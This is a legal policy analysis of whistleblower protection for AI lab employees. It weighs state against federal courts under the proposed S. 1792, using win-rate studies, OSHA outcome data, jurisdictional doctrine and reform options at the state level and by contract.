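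Congress has sometimes treated the right to sue under federal law separately from access to federal court. The Federal Employers' Liability Act of 1908 gives injured railway workers a federal claim against their employers, but a worker who files in state court can stay there because 28 U.S.C. 1445(a) bars the employer from moving the case to federal court. Diversity jurisdiction lets a federal judge hear a case in which state law determines the worker's rights.

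Supporters of S. 1792 mostly argue that AI workers need protection. Schweller (2025), in *Senator*, reports that Grassley said in an interview that AI employees had come to him with concerns and that non-disclosure agreements kept others from telling Congress what they knew. Advocates added that nuclear and airline workers have their own whistleblower laws and AI workers do not. A federal claim would address those complaints even if only state courts could hear it.

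### Who wants to be in federal court?

State claims seldom reach federal court when the employee and the lab are both Californian, and *Martinson* and *Eastman* suggest that citing a federal law will not usually change that. Claims by staff who live outside California can get there through diversity jurisdiction. For example, a San Francisco lab can remove a suit that its Brooklyn engineer files in New York.

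In most of the removal disputes, the employer wanted to be in federal court and the employee did not. The law firm Proskauer concluded from *Martinson* that employers should expect to keep litigating such claims in state court, even when the federal rules involved are complex. On the plaintiffs' side, Fisher and Grombacher (2020) write in *Avoiding removal and obtaining remand* that many plaintiffs' lawyers prefer state court and that defence lawyers will often do everything they can to leave it.

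Not every plaintiff has that preference. *Why do in-state plaintiffs invoke diversity jurisdiction?* reports that plaintiffs sued in their own state's federal court in 27% of the 2019 diversity cases between US citizens in which the plaintiff had a lawyer. That figure covers every kind of dispute, so it may not be a good guide to employment cases, but it does show that some plaintiffs value a federal forum.

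### The case for a federal forum

The most common argument for a federal forum is uniformity. Modesitt (2016) attributes the lack of coherent whistleblower doctrine partly to differences among state statutes and between state and federal ones. A lab with offices in San Francisco, New York and Austin faces three different tests for the same refusal by an employee. But a federal judge hearing a California claim applies California law, so moving the case to federal court would not make the rules uniform. A federal statute would come closer, although S. 1792 would add a national rule to the state rules without replacing them.

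Access to evidence is a better reason to prefer federal court. A federal subpoena can reach a witness anywhere in the country, though it usually cannot make her travel more than 100 miles to testify outside her own state. Nearly every state has adopted a uniform procedure for questioning witnesses in other states, so for most witnesses the practical difference is some extra paperwork in state court.

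A federal court's advantage is larger when the witness works for the federal government. The San Francisco engineer who refused to sign the false safety statement may need someone at the agency to testify that the statement mattered. The federal government's immunity generally prevents a state court from compelling that testimony. She would have to ask the agency and, if it said no, challenge the refusal in a separate federal suit. In the Ninth Circuit, a federal judge already hearing her case could order the testimony under the ordinary rules of evidence gathering, under *Exxon Shipping v. Department of the Interior* (1994).

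Federal courts also have more experience with classified material, which could matter to staff who work on military or intelligence projects. They have security officers and secure storage, which most state courts lack. But that experience does not always help the employee. Jeffrey Sterling, a CIA officer, sued the agency for race discrimination, and in 2005 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his case because trying it would have exposed state secrets.

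Supporters also say a federal forum would help employees in states with weak laws. But the engineer in Georgia needs a federal claim, which a state judge could also enforce.

### The case against

Several features of federal procedure favour employers. A federal civil jury must normally be unanimous, while in California nine of twelve jurors are enough. An employer in federal court can ask the judge to end the case before trial by pointing out that the employee lacks evidence on an essential point, whereas in California's courts the employer must first produce evidence of its own. Because employers hold most of the documents, this difference can decide a refusal case.

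Federal judges can also misapply state employment law, as one did in the case of Wallen Lawson, the paint salesman. They are reluctant to extend a state's law beyond what its own courts have decided. That reluctance would hurt an employee who asked a federal court to recognize a new public policy against some dangerous use of AI.

Some state laws are also more generous than S. 1792, notably on refusals and punitive damages. An employee keeps those rights if her state claim moves to federal court, but she would not have them if she relied on the bill alone.

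### What the win rates show

Cornell law professors Kevin Clermont and Theodore Eisenberg published the best-known study of removal in 1998. Using federal court records on every civil case, they counted plaintiffs' wins as a share of all judgments for either side. Plaintiffs won 71% of judgments in diversity cases that began in federal court, but 34% in those that defendants had removed from state court. The gap narrowed but did not disappear when they allowed for differences such as the type of claim. They thought that removal itself might hurt plaintiffs, but they could not rule out that the removed cases were weaker.

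Figures on employment cases point the same way. The Economic Policy Institute's *Comparison of outcomes of employment arbitration and litigation* puts three sets of results side by side, with awards in 2005 dollars:

| | Federal court, discrimination claims | State court, claims not about civil rights | Compulsory arbitration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 1,430 | 145 | 1,213 |
| Employee won | 36.4% | 57% | 21.4% |
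| Median award to employees who won | $176,426 | $85,560 | $36,500 |
| Average award, counting losses as zero | $143,497 | $328,008 | $23,548 |
| Average time to trial or hearing | 709 days | 723 days | 362 days |

A refusal claim resembles the claims in the state-court column more than those in the federal one, but the table does not compare the same claim in both courts. Discrimination cases go badly for employees in general. *How Employment Discrimination Plaintiffs Fare in Federal Court* (Clermont and Schwab 2004) found that these plaintiffs lose disproportionately both before trial and at trial. *Why Whistleblowers Lose* (Modesitt 2013) reports later figures from Clermont and Schwab, in which discrimination plaintiffs won 15% of the cases that did not settle, compared with 51% for other federal plaintiffs.

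Plaintiffs win at nearly the same rate in state and federal court when the claims are alike. *Litigation Outcomes in State and Federal Courts* compared jury trials from 1991 and 1992 and found that plaintiffs won 62% of contract cases in state court and 60% in federal court. The study is old and does not single out employment cases, but it is a reason not to read too much into the difference between 57% and 36.4%.

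Very little research covers whistleblowers in particular. Modesitt searched a commercial database for state-court opinions from the first three months of 2012 and found 34 that dealt with the substance of a whistleblower claim. Employers had won in the trial court in 26 of them, 17 times without a trial. Appeals courts upheld 21 of those 26 rulings. But 28 of the 34 opinions came from appeals courts, and employees who settle or win outright seldom produce an appeal, so she could not say whether her sample was typical. She also describes an earlier study of California juries, which found that whistleblowers won 63% of verdicts and discrimination plaintiffs won 50%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

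Together, those studies suggest that whistleblowers in state court fare poorly until they reach a jury. Nobody seems to have comparable figures for state-law whistleblower claims in federal court.

Case selection limits all these comparisons. Win rates cover only disputes that end in a judgment, and most settle first. If employers in one court settle the strong claims and fight the weak ones, employees will win few judgments there even if judges and juries treat them well. The parties also influence which court hears the case. A plaintiff who files in federal court has usually decided that it suits her case, while a removed case involves a plaintiff who chose state court and an employer willing to pay to litigate the move. No one has randomly assigned similar cases to the two systems, which would be a cleaner test.

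Newer research addresses part of this problem, but for the choice between arbitration and litigation. *Comparing Mandatory Arbitration and Litigation* (Colvin and Gough, 2014) reports a survey of 1,256 lawyers who represent employees. Employees won less often in arbitration and received less when they did win, and lawyers were less willing to take a case if the client had signed an arbitration clause. An endowment of the trial lawyers' association funded the work, and no employers' lawyers responded to the survey. *A Tale of Two Forums* (Gough, 2021) reanalysed the survey and found that employees still fared worse in arbitration after controlling for the legal basis of the claim, the size of the employer, and the characteristics of the lawyer and employee.

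The limited evidence leans slightly towards a Californian engineer being better off in state court than in federal court. It shows more clearly that she is worse off in arbitration. S. 1792's ban on compulsory arbitration may therefore help her more than the clause that lets her sue in federal court.

### What happens at the Labor Department

Under S. 1792 an employee would start at the Labor Department, where few whistleblowers get a ruling in their favour. The latest breakdown that OSHA, the department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration, has published is for the 2023 fiscal year. These are OSHA's figures for all the statutes it enforces and for Sarbanes-Oxley, which has a procedure like the bill's:

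| Outcome | All statutes, 2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2018–2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decided for the employee | 23 (0.6%) | 2 (1.8%) | 9 (1.1%) |
| Settled | 868 (23.8%) | 17 (14.9%) | 156 (19.4%) |
| Dismissed | 2,154 (59.0%) | 73 (64.0%) | 466 (58.0%) |
| Withdrawn | 562 (15.4%) | 10 (8.8%) | 83 (10.3%) |
| Taken to federal court | 42 (1.2%) | 12 (10.5%) | 89 (11.1%) |
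| Total | 3,649 | 114 | 803 |

An employee was about 17 times as likely to settle a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint as to win a ruling on it, though the figures do not show how good the settlements were. After a dismissal, the employee can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge and may still go to court if the department takes too long over its final decision. The table therefore understates how many complaints end up in federal court. But a study by Richard Moberly of the statute's early years, which Modesitt summarises, found that employees won only 6.5% of cases before an administrative judge, compared with 3.6% at the investigation stage.

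Delay is harder to judge. OSHA's 2027 budget request reported that pending investigations were on average 151 days old in fiscal 2025, down from 187 a year earlier. The newer figure is under the bill's 180 days, but it measures the age of unfinished cases and leaves out the hearing and review that can follow. The agency's target for 2026 was an average of at most 260 days. Its whistleblower staff has shrunk from 145 in 2023 to 114.

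The same request proposed moving all but one of the 25 whistleblower statutes to a new Office of Civil Rights, which would presumably handle AI complaints as well. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* (2026) quotes Richard Miller, a former policy director for House Democrats, who predicted that the transferred cases "are going to rot". Congress may never fund the office. Even if the cases did stall, the kick-out provision would let a lab employee move hers to federal court after 180 days, though that is a long wait for someone on a work visa or someone who has to decide whether to buy vested options before they expire.

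### Why agreement and state law are not enough

Article III of the Constitution lists the kinds of cases that federal courts may hear. It lets Congress decide whether to create lower federal courts and which of those cases they may hear. A district court can therefore hear a case only if it is of a kind listed in Article III and Congress has passed a statute giving the court jurisdiction over it.

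The parties cannot give a federal court jurisdiction by consent, because the limits on jurisdiction protect the division of power between Congress, the courts and the states, which the parties cannot waive. In *Capron v. Van Noorden* (1804), a man sued in a federal court in North Carolina and lost. He then asked the Supreme Court to throw out the judgment because he had never shown that the lower court had jurisdiction, and the Supreme Court did so, even though he had chosen the lower court himself. If an engineer and her lab were both Californian, a clause in her contract sending all disputes to the federal court in San Francisco would fail for the same reason.

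People can change the facts on which jurisdiction depends. If the engineer moves to Nevada, intends to stay, and then sues, she is a citizen of Nevada and can use diversity jurisdiction. Her motive for moving does not matter if the move is real. She can also add a genuine federal claim.

A state legislature, like the parties, cannot give a federal court jurisdiction. California could amend section 1102.5 to say that employees may sue in federal court, but a federal judge would have to ignore the amendment. The most a state can do is make a claim depend on a contested federal question, as New York did in the arbitration law that Andrea Tantaros relied on.

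In practice, only Congress can open the federal courts to these whistleblower claims. The Supreme Court could also do so, because the limits in the *Grable* test come from its own reading of section 1331, which it could read more generously without a new statute. Its decisions since *Grable* make that unlikely. Federal judges also used to infer private rights of action from statutes that did not mention them, but *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) limited them to rights that Congress intended to create. The same decision held that an agency's regulation cannot create a right to sue if the statute behind it does not. A federal AI agency could therefore issue more rules that employees might refuse to break, but those rules could not give employees a federal claim if they were fired for refusing.

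### What Congress could do

| Reform | Does it create new protection? | Could the San Francisco engineer use federal court? | Could the lab remove her case? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A federal retaliation claim | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she brings that claim |
| A federal retaliation claim with a ban on removal | Yes | Yes | No |
| A right to sue for breach of a federal AI safety law | Only if it covers retaliation | Only if it covers retaliation | Yes, if she brings that claim |
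| Jurisdiction over state claims that depend on federal law | No | Yes, if her claim depends on federal law | Yes |
| Looser diversity rules, as for class actions | No | No | No |
| Treating a lab as a citizen only of the state where it is incorporated | No | Yes, unless she lives in that state | Yes, unless Congress forbids it |

The simplest approach is a federal retaliation claim, as in S. 1792. If the clause covered refusals as well as reports, it would give employees both protection and a federal forum. Congress could then copy the railway workers' statute and forbid removal, so that the employee could choose the court. She could go to federal court if she wanted agency witnesses, or stay in state court if she wanted a California jury. Labs would object that only employees could forum shop.

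Adding a private right of action to a federal AI safety law such as the FRONTIER Act might do little for an engineer whom a lab fired for refusing to hide an incident. A right to sue over a breach normally belongs to the people injured by the breach. Her injury came from the dismissal, not the missing report, so the lab would argue that the right was not meant for her. To protect her, Congress would have to mention retaliation expressly. Employees still in their jobs could not use the right simply to enforce the law, because the Constitution requires a plaintiff in federal court to have suffered a concrete harm of her own. The reform would help indirectly by giving a state claim based on the same safety law a better chance of passing the *Grable* test, because a federal right of action is the "welcome mat" that was missing in *Merrell Dow*.

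The Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 instead loosened the diversity rules. For class actions with at least 100 members and more than $5 million at stake, it requires only that one class member come from a different state than one defendant. It also lets a company remove a case from its home state's courts to federal court and allows appeals of remand orders. The Act makes exceptions for mainly local disputes. The Constitution permits the looser rule because Article III doesn't require every plaintiff to come from a different state than every defendant. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Tashire* (1967) that this requirement comes from the diversity statute.

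That model would not help a California engineer who sues only a California lab on her own, because no two parties would be citizens of different states. It would matter mainly in group suits, or where a New York engineer sued both a California lab and her New York manager. In that second situation, the lab could remove a case that she can now keep in state court. Businesses had pressed for the 2005 Act because they wanted class actions out of state courts.

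Congress could open federal court to the San Francisco engineer by changing where a company counts as a citizen. Until 1958, a corporation was a citizen only of the state that had incorporated it. Congress then added the state of its principal place of business, to keep essentially local disputes out of federal court. If Congress dropped that addition for AI retaliation cases, Anthropic and OpenAI would be citizens of Delaware alone, and a Californian could sue either of them in federal court under section 1102.5. Unless Congress said otherwise, the labs could also remove her case from state to federal court, since they would no longer be home-state defendants.

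Neither kind of diversity reform would give anyone a new claim, and neither would a statute that opened federal courts to every state retaliation claim based on a refusal to break federal law. That statute would overrule *Eastman* in practice, and employers would probably use it most, since they wanted a different result in that case.

### The constitutional limit

Congress probably could not send every lab employee's state claim to federal court just by declaring such cases federal. Suppose a Californian engineer sues a California lab because it fired her for refusing to violate SB 53. Both parties are from the same state and every legal question is about state law, so the dispute is outside the categories of cases that Article III lets federal courts hear.

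The Supreme Court came close to this question in *Verlinden v. Central Bank of Nigeria* (1983), in which a Dutch company had sued the bank in New York over a contract for cement. Congress had given federal courts power over suits against foreign states, even when state or foreign law governed the claim. The Court unanimously upheld the statute, but it did so because every such suit requires a judge to apply federal rules on when a foreign state is immune. In *Mesa v. California* (1989), the Court read the statute that lets federal officers move cases to federal court as requiring a federal defence, partly because a law that only granted jurisdiction would raise grave constitutional doubts.

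Some scholars argue that Congress may give federal courts jurisdiction over purely state-law cases to protect a federal interest, such as national security. The Supreme Court has never adopted that theory. Congress does not need it here, because it can regulate employment at companies that do business across state lines and so can write a federal rule. Even a modest rule, such as one that forbids firing an employee for refusing to breach a state AI safety law, would make the case arise under federal law. Congress therefore has a constitutional reason to create a federal right if it wants federal courts to hear these cases.

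### Reforms that need no federal court

California could fix the main weakness in its refusal clause, much as New York did, by adding "reasonable cause to believe" to section 1102.5(c). Under that wording, Patrick Nejadian would have had to show only that his reading of the building rules was reasonable. Because the leading labs have their headquarters in California and Washington, changes in those two states could cover much of the industry's staff. They would not cover an engineer in Austin or Atlanta.

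Amending a whistleblower statute does not guarantee that employees will do better in court. Minnesota's legislature amended its statute in 2013, and the state's supreme court later held that judges should no longer examine an employee's motives when deciding whether she reported in good faith. According to the Minnesota State Bar Association's *Are Minnesota's whistleblower protections effectively exposing illegality or simply blowing hot air?* (2020), an analysis of later rulings found little support for the idea that this had helped employees in the early stages of litigation. However, Minnesota's change concerned reports and motives, while the change California needs would remove the exact ground on which Nejadian lost.

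States can also limit secrecy agreements. Since 2022 California has barred employers from using separation agreements to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. Companies can still protect other confidential information, so a lab can use such an agreement to keep people from disclosing a danger that breaks no law. California's legislature could extend the ban to protect reports of serious danger made to a regulator. Washington's statute already has the kind of ban that supporters want added to S. 1792. An employer there breaks the law merely by asking for a forbidden term and owes the employee at least $10,000.

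A lab could also promise in its contracts not to punish staff who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal or gravely dangerous, not to take back their equity, and not to insist on arbitration. The promise could extend to contractors and outside evaluators, and to dangerous but lawful conduct that legislators have been slow to address. The employee would enforce it in state court as an ordinary contract.

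Ali describes how courts in the 1970s and 1980s let employees sue over promises implied in staff handbooks, until employers learned to add prominent disclaimers and judges stopped finding promises there. A statement on a lab's website that it welcomes dissent therefore helps an employee little in court, while a signed term that expressly limits at-will employment helps much more. Even with such a term, the employee would usually recover only lost pay, and the lab could leave the term out of the next contract it offered.

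Congress could help without opening a federal court. A 2022 statute lets employees avoid forced arbitration of sexual harassment claims, whether state or federal. If Congress extended it to AI retaliation claims, the San Francisco engineer could take her section 1102.5 claim to a California jury.
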